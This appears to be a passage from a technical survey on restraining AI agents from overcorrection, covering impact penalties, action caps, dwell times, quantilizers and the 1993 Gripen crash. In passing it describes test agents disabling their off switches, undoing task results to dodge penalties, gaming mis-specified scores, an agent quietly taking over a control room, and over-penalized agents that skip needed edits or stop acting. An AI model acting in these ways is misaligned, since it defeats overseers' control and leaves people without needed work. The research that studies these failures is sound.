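Coding agents edited less often when they had permission to make no change, but they also skipped edits that the code needed. Researchers have tried a more systematic form of restraint, in which an agent pays a penalty for changing the world and so has a reason to act only when the task is worth the disturbance. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as

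U = u − μR

where u is the agent's score on its task, R is its impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. They had in mind very powerful AIs with badly specified goals, such as one that stops spam by shutting down the internet. The same penalty might also restrain an agent that has the right goal but corrects too hard.

With a suitable penalty weight μ, designers don't have to list the forbidden changes in advance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot whose shortest path runs through a vase with one that has to make an omelette. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer, so even a modest penalty is enough to make the first robot do it. The second robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

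To calculate R, a designer needs a baseline state of the world and a distance, which measures how far the actual state is from that baseline.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. A "never-acted" baseline is the familiar no-intervention baseline, in which the agent does nothing from the beginning. A "skipped-action" baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had behaved as it did until now and left out only its present action. (The technical names for these last two are inaction and stepwise inaction.)

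Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square, which it can reach just as fast without touching the sushi. But when the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized if the sushi is eaten, because that change is irreversible, so it takes the dish off the belt. Stopping a change that others want and that the agent did not cause is called interference. The other two baselines don't penalize the agent for the eaten sushi, because the customer would eat it even if the agent did nothing.

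In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to lift the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so comparing against that outcome counts the intact vase as impact at every later step. To avoid this repeated penalty, the agent lifts the vase off, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing the benefit of a task in this way is called offsetting. The skipped-action baseline prevents it by penalizing each action only once.

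Some offsetting is useful, however. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the skipped-action baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so it leaves the door open. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to its task, like the open door, and keep those that were the point of the task, like the rescued vase. The paper finds that existing baselines either allowed both kinds of offsetting or removed the incentive for both.

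### The same baselines in a stable system

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also gives a formal test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the impact term. If the agent could then score higher by acting than by following the baseline, the impact term gives it an incentive to intervene.

The starting-state baseline fails this test in the running model, with its multiplier of 0.9 and noise of variance 1. Suppose the system starts on target, and the agent has no task but is penalized by the square of the system's distance from its starting state. If the agent sees deviations immediately, its best rule is to remove 0.9 units for every unit of deviation, which lowers the variance from 5.3 to 1. A penalty meant to make the agent cautious therefore makes it a high-gain controller that acts at every step. Even if the record looks steadier, the system may have lost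 resilience, as the hearts in CAST did. If the readings are two steps old, a gain of 0.9 makes the system unstable.

If the agent starts just after a disturbance, when the deviation is 10, the system's natural recovery counts as a departure from the starting state. To avoid the penalty, the agent has to push the system away from its target by one unit at every step, which keeps the deviation at 10.

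With the never-acted baseline, an agent without a task has no reason to touch the system. But suppose its task is to remove a deviation of 10, and it does so in one step. Left alone, the deviation would have shrunk to 9, then 8.1, then 7.3. The agent is penalized for the difference between these values and zero, although that difference is the benefit it was meant to provide, and it could reduce the penalty by pushing the deviation back up. With the skipped-action baseline, the agent is penalized once for the correction and has no reason to reverse it. Of the three baselines, this one suits a stable system best, as long as each action's effects are easy to see.

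### Relative reachability and attainable utility

One obvious distance is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It has the drawback that the penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, which is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

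Here N is the number of states, b is the baseline state, c is the current state, and the sum runs over every state s. R(c; s) is the reachability of s from c. It equals 1 if the world is already in s and 0 if s cannot be reached. Otherwise, it shrinks by a constant factor for each step needed to reach s.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them. With the penalty written as an average over n goals, the agent's reward for action a in state s is

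R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

where R is the task reward, Q is the best score still attainable on an auxiliary goal, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Gains count as well as losses, for a reason that has to do with shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch increases what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

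A small example shows how such a penalty affects the choice between acting and waiting. A pond can be high, normal, low or silted up. The agent can raise or lower the water by one level per step, and it can flush the pond at any level, which silts it up permanently. The pond is at its normal level and will stay there if the agent waits. Releasing some water earns a reward of 1 and leaves the pond low, while flushing earns 3. If each step needed multiplies reachability by 0.9, the values are:

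| From | High | Normal | Low | Silted up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Low | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Silted up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Releasing water reduces the reachability of the high level by 0.09 and of the normal level by 0.1, an average loss of about 0.05 over the four states. Flushing reduces the reachability of three of the states by 0.9, 1 and 0.9, an average loss of 0.70 over all four. The agent's choice depends on the weight of the penalty.

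| Weight | Wait | Release | Flush | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 2.30 | Flush |
| 5 | 0 | 0.76 | −0.50 | Release |
| 25 | 0 | −0.19 | −14.50 | Wait |

The agent releases water at any weight between about 3 and 21. If the auxiliary goals are to reach each of the four states, the attainable utility penalty for releasing water is 0.07 instead of 0.05, because it also counts the low level becoming easier to reach. The agent then waits at weights above about 14.

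A designer might begin with a very large weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this isn't safe, because the agent could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. This can happen with the pond too. If releasing water earned only 0.1, the agent would wait at any weight above about 4.3 and flush the pond at any weight below it, and no weight would make it release just a little water.

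### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

When Krakovna and colleagues paired either relative reachability or attainable utility with the skipped-action baseline in the 2018 gridworlds, the agent avoided interference, offsetting and irreversible damage. Turner and colleagues (2019) then ran five tests to see whether an agent would wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

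| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Attainable utility, skipped-action baseline | None |
| Attainable utility, never-acted baseline | Vase |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Off switch |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Off switch, vase |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline as their method and counted gains. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about the baseline and the treatment of gains than about which distance is better. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from wedging the crate, presumably because a wedged crate interferes with many different goals.

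These worlds had at most dozens of states, and usually only one thing could go wrong. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. An agent moves around the grid, building or removing patterns for reward. No cell is born or dies in the squares next to the agent, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking past. Agents trained only on the reward performed well but caused large side effects.

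In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents with attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal. They measured side effects by comparing where the fragile green cells were at the end with where they would have been without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
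|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The experiments also tested a penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state. In the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, this penalty limited side effects at least as well as the attainable utility penalty in most cases, though the agent earned less reward. In the fourth task, where some cells did change by themselves, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. This is the clearest experimental evidence against using the starting state as the baseline in a system that varies naturally.

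Restraint depended on the weight here too. As Turner and colleagues raised λ, the agents became more conservative and eventually stopped moving.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Attainable utility preservation is hard to apply to language-model agents because nobody can calculate the best score an agent could still achieve on each auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces those scores with ratings from a panel of overseers, such as smaller models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its ratings and those of a cautious default action. The weight of the penalty rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a safe one. In text-based adventure games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations and preserved most of the reward.

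Adjusting the weight in this way is itself feedback control. Overman and Bayati prove that if the default action is always harmless, the average rate of harm approaches a chosen target, even when reports of harm arrive late. But the average could stay on target while the agent alternates between acting recklessly and barely acting. Overman and Bayati also say the method is less suited to rare catastrophes, because its guarantee covers only the long-run rate of harm.

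Penalizing one known kind of harm is simpler. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents could do favors for one another, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty for this harm lowered the rate of harm among trap favors from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also did fewer favors overall (70.5% instead of 77.5%), so part of the improvement came from helping less. Feedback about the effects of earlier actions seemed to help agents keep cooperating while choosing safer ways to do so.

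Developers also use rough substitutes for reachability. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that mark a software tool as read-only or destructive, and guards that block hard-to-reverse actions. The labels are only advisory, and read-only actions aren't always harmless. In the tests of *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), reading information could permanently prevent the agent from making a change it needed to make later. According to the same paper, recent side-effect evaluations focus on actions that change something and treat an unnecessary read as a wasted step at worst.

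### When harm builds up over many actions

The skipped-action baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the agent can't prevent the damage, so the baseline also includes a broken vase and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

The usual way to penalize delayed effects is to compare simulated futures. The agent predicts what would happen if it took an action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it did nothing at all. If the action is letting go of a vase, the vase breaks only in the first future, so the penalty applies when the agent lets go.

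Turner and colleagues (2019) show how much the choice of comparison can matter, using an agent that has two chances to disable its off switch. If the agent skips the first chance, it can still use the second, so disabling the switch looks almost harmless when compared with waiting for one moment. With their default settings, the raw penalty would be 1 under that comparison and 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. The version of their method that didn't simulate futures failed this test.

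Simulated futures do not solve the problem of overcorrection, however. In the earlier run with a gain of 1.0 and a delay of two steps, the corrections that arrive at steps 3, 4 and 5 shrink from 10 to 9 to 8.1 units. Over the same steps, the gap between the actual deviation and that of an untouched system grows from 10 to 18 to 24.3. A penalty measured against the never-acted baseline reflects this growth, but with the skipped-action baseline, the agent's penalty falls while the oscillation builds.

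Simulating an idle future after each action doesn't help, because in this model the effect of any single correction fades by a tenth at every step. A correction of 10 units therefore has the same simulated impact whether it arrives in time to help or so late that it makes things worse. The harm comes from the later corrections, which the simulation leaves out because it assumes the agent stops. To detect the harm, the agent would have to simulate all the corrections its rule would go on to make and compare the result with a future in which it never acts. Lindner and colleagues also call for new ways of simulating the future so that impact measures can properly account for delayed effects.

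Such a simulation has to cover the right period. Turner and colleagues looked nine steps ahead and compared the two futures only at the end. A comparison at a single step can miss an oscillation. In the example, the deviation is −18.4 at step 5 and 29.6 at step 9, but only −1.0 at step 7. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) instead add up the differences over all future steps, giving later ones less weight.

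The simulation also needs an accurate model of the system. In the gridworlds, researchers supplied a perfect one. An agent that wrongly believes its readings are current would predict deviations of −1.0, then 0.1, then almost nothing, and conclude that its rule is safe. A penalty computed with the agent's own model therefore can't protect against errors in that model, which are a main cause of overcorrection.

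The choice of distance also matters. Relative reachability measures lost options, and a system that swings back and forth without collapsing may not lose any. The pond's agent could raise and lower the water forever and incur very little penalty. Attainable utility also penalizes easily reversed actions only lightly, so both measures are better at preventing collapse than oscillation. Turner and colleagues (2020) regard this light penalty as an advantage, and it is one for an agent that moves crates and puts them back. Preventing oscillation calls for measuring distance directly in the variable that is swinging, or for limiting the agent's actions directly.

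In chaotic systems, where tiny changes have large consequences later, every action looks important. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then decides a close election partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, since nobody could have predicted it, and suggest comparing the probabilities of broad outcomes with and without the AI. Lindner and colleagues point out that a more capable agent could predict more of these consequences. Under a simple penalty, it would have more reason to do nothing, or its designers would have to lower the penalty's weight so far that the agent could cause real side effects. This runs against the argument that more capable agents intervene more forcefully, but only for agents with such a penalty.

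Many low-impact AIs might also have a large impact together, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. That might stop the agents from deliberately working together, but it would make overcorrection harder to detect. In the earlier example, four agents, each with a gain of 0.3, together destabilized a system that any one of them would have steadied alone. An agent that ignored the other three would calculate that its own corrections were harmless.

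Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, doubts that impact measures can work at all for advanced agents in open-ended environments, because the measures require someone to define and observe the state of the world. He argues that developers can rule out harmful single actions but can't be sure about sequences of thousands or millions of them. The state of a power grid or a warehouse is easier to define and observe, since operators already measure most of the variables that matter.

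### Scoring the outcome against a world without the agent

Impact penalties apply to every departure from the baseline, including improvements. Marklund and colleagues instead use their baseline value, the value of the world without the agent, as a threshold. They count anything worth less, according to what people actually want, as detrimental.

To grade how bad a detrimental outcome is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the orthogonal value. This is the value of a random history of the world that is independent of human preferences, drawn from the distribution that the shortest computer program can describe. Their example is a player who has spent a long time building a city in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. An orthogonal history might replace the city with randomly chosen blocks or with empty air. Losing the city would be a catastrophe for the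 player, but a malicious agent could do worse by building a city the player detests. They chose this reference point over the worst possible outcome because the usual fear about AI is that it will be indifferent to human wishes, not malicious.

For any η between 0 and 1, they call performance V "η-catastrophic" if

V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

where V∅ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value. In their toy grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scored 3.9 would have destroyed half of what people would otherwise have had, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. The agent from the earlier example that scored 5 has destroyed about 36%.

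This definition avoids both conveyor-belt problems. An agent gains nothing by saving the sushi from a customer who wants to eat it, or by breaking a vase that people want to keep. Marklund and colleagues developed the definition to study misaligned AI, but it does not refer to what the agent was trying to do, so it applies equally to a well-meaning agent that makes a stable system oscillate.

The definition requires someone to know what people want, whereas impact penalties were designed to work without that knowledge. It is meant for analyzing agents, not for training them. It can also understate slow damage. In the toy grid, each step counts for 10% less than the one before, so a loss 20 steps later has 12% of its full weight. An evaluator worried about a delayed collapse would need to discount the future much less.

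### When doing nothing is a poor baseline

Doing nothing is often dangerous when an agent is already in control. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if the agent driving it stops acting. Using inaction as the baseline for measuring impact can also let careless behavior go unnoticed. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash caused by inaction.

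A penalty on all change can discourage necessary action. Suppose deviations grow by a factor of 1.1 per step when nobody acts. A deviation of 10 would reach 67 after 20 steps, so an agent that brings it to zero would have a measured impact of 67 compared with inaction. The measured impact grows with the severity of the disaster the agent prevents. Penalizing only losses of reachability would avoid this, but it would also remove the protection against an agent that disables its off switch.

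A better default for the car would be to follow the road, and for a power plant it might be a tested shutdown procedure. Such defaults differ from task to task, and designing them takes expert knowledge. Lindner and colleagues consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

In some settings it isn't clear what doing nothing means. A trading agent with an open position can stop placing orders, but it is still exposed to every price change. Armstrong and Levinstein define inaction as the AI never having been switched on, and imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas so that it has a tiny chance of failing. They note in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably just try to switch the AI on again. The comparison would then be between an AI that started today and one that started a few minutes later.

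Stopping an agent may also fail to restore the world as it would have been without it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people whose skill grows when they do a task themselves and declines when they delegate it to an AI. They delegate more when the AI does better than they would. Depending on where they start, people end up either practicing independently or relying on the AI. Once they have crossed the boundary into reliance, stopping the agent today would leave no skilled operators, though there would still be some if it had never been deployed. An agent could therefore be harmless compared with stopping today and still have left people worse off than if they had never used it.

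*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility and the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues (2020) both preserve the agent's own options rather than those of the people affected. An agent that slowly takes over a control room might keep all of its options while the staff lose theirs.

Marklund and colleagues mention a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that uses another baseline, an agent that hands every decision to a human. This avoids having to define inaction, but operators would have to run the system themselves from time to time to stay in practice.

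## Limiting the size, speed and frequency of actions

Unlike impact penalties, direct limits restrict what the agent can do to the system regardless of its predictions. Separate software can enforce these limits.

| Limit | Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | No action is larger than a fixed size | Too high a gain, or a gross error such as an extra zero |
| Rate limit | The action changes by at most a fixed amount per step | Sudden jumps and reversals |
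| Dead band | No action while the deviation is small | Reacting to noise |
| Minimum wait | No new action for a set time after the last one | Correcting again before the first correction shows |

The spending limit that steadied the beer game was a cap. Unlike Brainard's smaller response, which shrinks every correction by the same proportion, a cap leaves small corrections unchanged.

### What a cap guarantees

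Take two copies of the running model with identical noise, and let an agent act on only one of them. In the untouched copy, nine-tenths of the deviation carries over at each step. In the other copy the same happens, but the agent also subtracts its action *u*. The noise cancels when we subtract one copy from the other, which leaves an equation for the gap *e* between them:

e(t+1) = 0.9 e(t) − u(t)

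The gap between where the system is and where it would be without the agent starts at zero. If no action is larger than *c* in either direction, the gap is at most *c* after one action, at most *c* + 0.9*c* after two, and so on. The sum *c*(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) never exceeds 10*c*, so neither does the gap. This bound doesn't depend on the agent's gain, delay or reasons for acting, so it holds even for an agent trying to do harm.

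With a cap of c = 0.2, the agent can shift the system by at most 2 units. Without the agent, the system has a standard deviation of about 2.3. If it collapses at a deviation of 10 and almost never passes 8 when left alone, the agent can cause a collapse only in the rare cases where the system would have reached 8 anyway.

Without a cap, the earlier controller with a gain of 1.0 and a delay of two steps turned a deviation of 10 into swings that reached 29.6 by step 9. With a cap of 0.2 on each action, the deviation is 2.8 at step 9, compared with 3.9 if nobody acts. The loop is still unstable, but the cap limits the permanent swing that follows to about 0.4 in each direction. When noise arrives at every step, the capped controller behaves roughly like one with a gain below 0.1, and by a standard approximation it lowers the variance by about a third.

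The guaranteed bound depends on the effect of an action, not the size of the command, so it triples if a unit of action moves the system three times as far as the designers think. Agents also need to share one cap, because four agents with caps of 0.2 each can together move the system by 8. The bound also depends on how quickly the system recovers.

| Multiplier | Largest shift after 20 steps, c = 0.2 | Largest shift ever |
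|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 11.5 | No limit |

If the share of a disturbance that remains after each step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the system still recovers by itself, and its operators may notice little difference from one day to the next. But the same cap on actions now allows ten times the damage, so anyone who relies on a cap has to keep measuring how fast the system recovers.

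### When a cap prevents rescue

If the multiplier is 1.1, the guarantee no longer holds, because the effect of each small push grows instead of fading. The cap also limits which deviations the agent can correct. The operators who could remove at most 2 units per step lost control of deviations above 20, and an agent with a cap of 0.2 can bring back only deviations below 2.

The most harm a capped agent can do in the stable system is 10c, which is also the largest deviation from which it can rescue the unstable one. Lowering the cap reduces both, so a designer who doesn't know which kind of system it is can't tell whether a lower cap makes it safer.

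Stein notes that a limit on how fast a control can change restricts recovery in the same way as a limit on its size. In *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*, Braslavsky and Middleton write that the common advice to keep the gain low, so that the controller never reaches its limits, is useful for systems that are stable when left alone but troublesome for unstable ones. They instead propose using one controller to return the system as fast as the control limits allow and an ordinary one for small deviations.

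### How a rate limit adds delay

A rate limit can cause overshoot because it prevents the agent from quickly withdrawing a correction. The controller with a gain of 1.0 and no delay brought a deviation of 10 to −1.0 and then almost to zero. If its correction can change by only 0.5 per step, the deviation instead runs 10, 8.5, 6.7, 4.5, 2.0, −0.2, −1.7, −2.6, −2.9 before it recovers. By step 5 the system has reached its target, but the correction has built up to 2 and takes several more steps to wind down.

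In the unstable system with a multiplier of 1.1, the same controller and rate limit easily correct a deviation of 2. But a deviation of 10 swings to −12.4, then to 22.2, and keeps growing, much as the simulated X-29 diverged after larger commands.

The lag can be calculated exactly for a command that swings steadily back and forth. When the command calls for twice the speed that the limit allows, the response trails it by 38 degrees of a cycle. At three times the speed, the lag is 58 degrees, and it approaches 90 as the demand rises. Even the 38-degree lag exceeds the X-29's phase margin, which was at most 35 degrees in Stein's design.

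When the limit is a rule and not a physical constraint, a simple remedy is to limit how fast the agent can increase a correction but let it drop the correction at once. In the stable example, this reduces the overshoot from 2.9 to 0.2.

### The Gripen crash in Stockholm

On 8 August 1993, a Swedish Gripen fighter crashed during a display over central Stockholm. The same pilot had been flying in the prototype crash that Stein mentions, four years earlier. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), from the Swedish accident investigation authority (SHK), traces the Stockholm crash to control surfaces that could not move as fast as the commands required.

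Coming out of a slow left turn, the pilot briefly pushed the stick fully to the right to level the wings. The aircraft rolled faster than expected, so the pilot moved the stick back to the left and forward. From then on the control surfaces moved at their maximum speed, and the delay between stick and response grew. The aircraft rolled past level, then did so again after the pilot corrected. When the pilot pulled back hard, the automatic stabilizer was also pushing the nose up because of the delays. The nose rose so fast that the control surfaces could no longer stop it.

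About 2.5 seconds passed between the start of the maneuver and the loss of control. The pilot ejected unhurt, and around 15 people on the ground reported injuries, mostly minor.

This was a pilot-induced oscillation, but the Gripen was not a stable system upset by a controller. Its airframe is unstable and feels stable to the pilot only because computers constantly correct it. The pilot and the stabilizer shared the limited movement of the control surfaces, and the pilot's commands used up the movement the stabilizer needed. According to SHK, all a pilot can do in such an oscillation is let go of the stick. Even then, the aircraft isn't left alone, because its computers keep correcting it.

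The aircraft had a warning for this condition, but engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms from some sensors, without analyzing how the delay would affect each one. By the time this warning appeared, the pilot no longer had enough control to act on it. A minimum wait that made sense for noisy sensors was far too long for this warning.

The manufacturer, Saab, had evidence of the danger. In its simulations, pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control if the wing's control surfaces moved at their maximum speed more than about 2% of the time. Saab also knew that the nose could rise beyond recovery, but judged that pilots wouldn't fly in a way that caused this. SHK considers that judgment reasonable, but thinks Saab should have analyzed the problem more deeply in light of the data. SHK also found that pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in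 real flight.

The repair added a limit on the pilot's stick commands. Flight International reports that new software restricted them whenever the control surfaces approached their maximum speed, which removed the lag when the pilot quickly reversed the stick. A limit does less harm if the controller accounts for it than if the controller keeps commanding more than the system can deliver.

### Controllers that keep summing their error

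Many controllers respond to the running total of past deviations as well as to the present deviation. This lets them cancel a steady push, which a controller that responds only to the present deviation can never remove completely. When the controller's actions are capped, the running total can cause a large overshoot that engineers call windup.

Suppose something pushes the running model up by 1 unit per step for 20 steps and then stops. The controller's correction is 0.4 times the current deviation plus 0.05 times the running total of deviations, capped at 0.5. The cap is too low to cancel the push, so the deviation climbs to 4.5 and the total to 65. When the push stops, the deviation falls to zero within six steps. But the total is so large that the controller keeps removing 0.5 per step for another 14 steps, and the deviation reaches −3.9. Without the controller, the deviation would have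 peaked at 8.8 and never gone below zero.

The overshoot stays within the bound, which is 5 units for a cap of 0.5. It is easy to prevent. If the controller stops adding to the total while it is at the cap, the deviation goes no lower than about −0.15. An AI agent could overshoot in a similar way if it kept a list of everything still to be fixed and continued working through it after the problem had passed.

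### Dead bands

A dead band suits a system that returns by itself, because small deviations fade without correction. In the running model, the two-standard-deviation threshold mentioned earlier would be a band of 4.6. In the unstable system, a deviation of 0.5 inside a band of 2 grows until it reaches the edge after 15 steps, so the dead band only postpones the correction and makes it larger.

A dead band doesn't fix a gain that is too high, either. With a gain of 1.0, a delay of two steps and a band of 2, the run that starts from 10 is the same up to step 9 as without the band, because the deviations that trigger its corrections are all outside the band. SHK even lists large dead zones in the control stick among the possible causes of pilot-induced oscillation, since the pilot moves the stick, sees no response and moves it further.

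Another problem is that a slight change in a noisy reading turns the agent on or off at the edge of the band. It helps to use separate thresholds for starting and stopping. For example, the agent might start acting when the deviation passes 4 and stop only when it is below 2. Engineers call this hysteresis.

### Minimum waits

An agent can avoid most of the danger of delay by waiting until each correction shows up in the readings before making another. With a delay of two steps, a correction first shows up three steps after the reading that prompted it. If the agent acts only once every three steps, each round multiplies the deviation by 0.729 − k, where 0.729 is 0.9³ and k is the gain. The largest stable gain is therefore about 1.73, compared with 0.65 for an agent that acts at every step.

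A gain of 1.0 produced growing swings without the wait. With the wait, the deviation shrinks over successive rounds, from 10 to −2.7, 0.7 and −0.2. The wait can delay the response to a new disturbance by up to two steps, which matters little in a system that is already recovering.

Waiting also matters when an agent switches a system between operating modes, such as those of a plant. Switching can destabilize the system even if each mode is stable. Let *x* and *y* be the deviations of two linked quantities. In mode A, half of each deviation carries over at every step, and twice the value of *y* is added to *x*. In mode B, half of each also carries over, but twice the value of *x* is added to *y*. Either mode alone brings both deviations to zero, although one of them may rise first. If the agent starts in mode A with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 and switches modes at every step, *y* rises to 4.25 after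 one cycle and 19.1 after two.

| Steps in each mode before switching | Growth per full cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 times |
| 2 | 4.1 times |
| 3 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 1.01 times |
| 5 | 0.39 times |

Hespanha and Morse prove in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999) that such systems stay stable if every mode is stable and the agent waits long enough between mode changes. Each mode has its own measure of total deviation, which shrinks at a steady rate while the mode lasts. Switching to another mode's measure can raise the value by up to some factor μ. If the measure shrinks by 10% per step and μ is 20, the agent needs to stay in each mode for about 29 steps to ensure that the shrinking outweighs the jumps.

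It was already known that a fixed wait is sufficient. The new result in 1999 was that the wait only has to be long enough on average. The number of switches in any period of length T must not exceed

N₀ + T/τ

where τ is the average wait and N₀ allows for an occasional burst. An agent can therefore switch several times in an emergency, as long as it switches rarely otherwise. The system still settles eventually, but the theorem doesn't promise a mild transition. With μ at 20, a burst of three switches might multiply the measure by up to 8,000 before it fades.

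Hespanha and Morse also explain why a fixed wait between switches does not suit every system. If the agent has chosen the wrong controller for a nonlinear system, the deviation may grow uncontrollably before the wait ends. They recommend hysteresis, which means the agent changes controllers only when another one looks better by a set margin. This can keep switching slow on average without forcing the agent to keep a bad controller.

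Designers of AI systems have begun to borrow these ideas. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) includes waiting times and delay in a design for AI agents that run a company's IT, but the design is a conceptual proposal with no test results.

### Choosing from what people already do

Caps and waits are harder to define for an agent whose actions are not numbers, such as one that writes emails or changes software settings. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits how unusual an action can be. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) explains the method. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human operator might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to work and picks at random from the best fraction *q*.

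With q = 0.01, the agent chooses from the best 1%. An action that was in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other action drops out. No action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected harm can't rise by more than that factor either. If one operator action in 100,000 causes a collapse, the quantilizer causes one in at most 1,000 choices. An agent that always took its top-ranked action might cause one every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. (*Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.)

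The protection this bound gives depends on the distribution of operator actions. If one operator action in 100 causes a collapse, an agent limited to a factor of 100 can still choose such an action every time. The actions in the top 1% are also extreme by definition. Suppose operators who see a deviation of 10 make corrections that average 3, with a standard deviation of 2, and the agent wrongly believes that larger corrections always work better. If the corrections follow a normal distribution, those in the top 1% average 8.3, a size that operators might choose but almost never do.

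Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies another condition, which is that the effects left out of the agent's score must be mainly losses, with a limit on any hidden gains. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a large hidden benefit and the other half do an equally large hidden harm. The average harm is zero, but the agent might pick only from the harmful half, and then no multiple of the average harm limits the damage.

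Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor guide to the real goal. In all three, they did better than agents that maximized the score. But plain imitation of the human demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilizing in two tasks, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation only in the third. The tests concern wrong goals, so they provide only indirect evidence about overcorrection.

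Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that making agents optimize less strongly will be worthwhile, because it weakens their planning everywhere. That objection applies less to a cap on one variable in a power grid, because the agent can still use its full planning ability.

### When choices repeat

The factor of 1/q applies to a single decision. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the total is still at most 1/q times what the operators would have caused. With q = 0.01 and an operator risk of one in a million per decision, 10,000 decisions carry a risk of about 1% for operators and up to 63% for a quantilizer.

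Overcorrection is worse than this because the harm comes from several corrections combined. Suppose operators make a large correction 1% of the time, independently at each step, and three in a row destabilize the system. They have a one-in-a-million chance of doing this at any given three consecutive steps. A quantilizer that ranks large corrections highest makes one at every step, so it is certain to destabilize the system. The probability rises by a factor of 100 for each step, or a million in total. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent, which is not true of delayed corrections.

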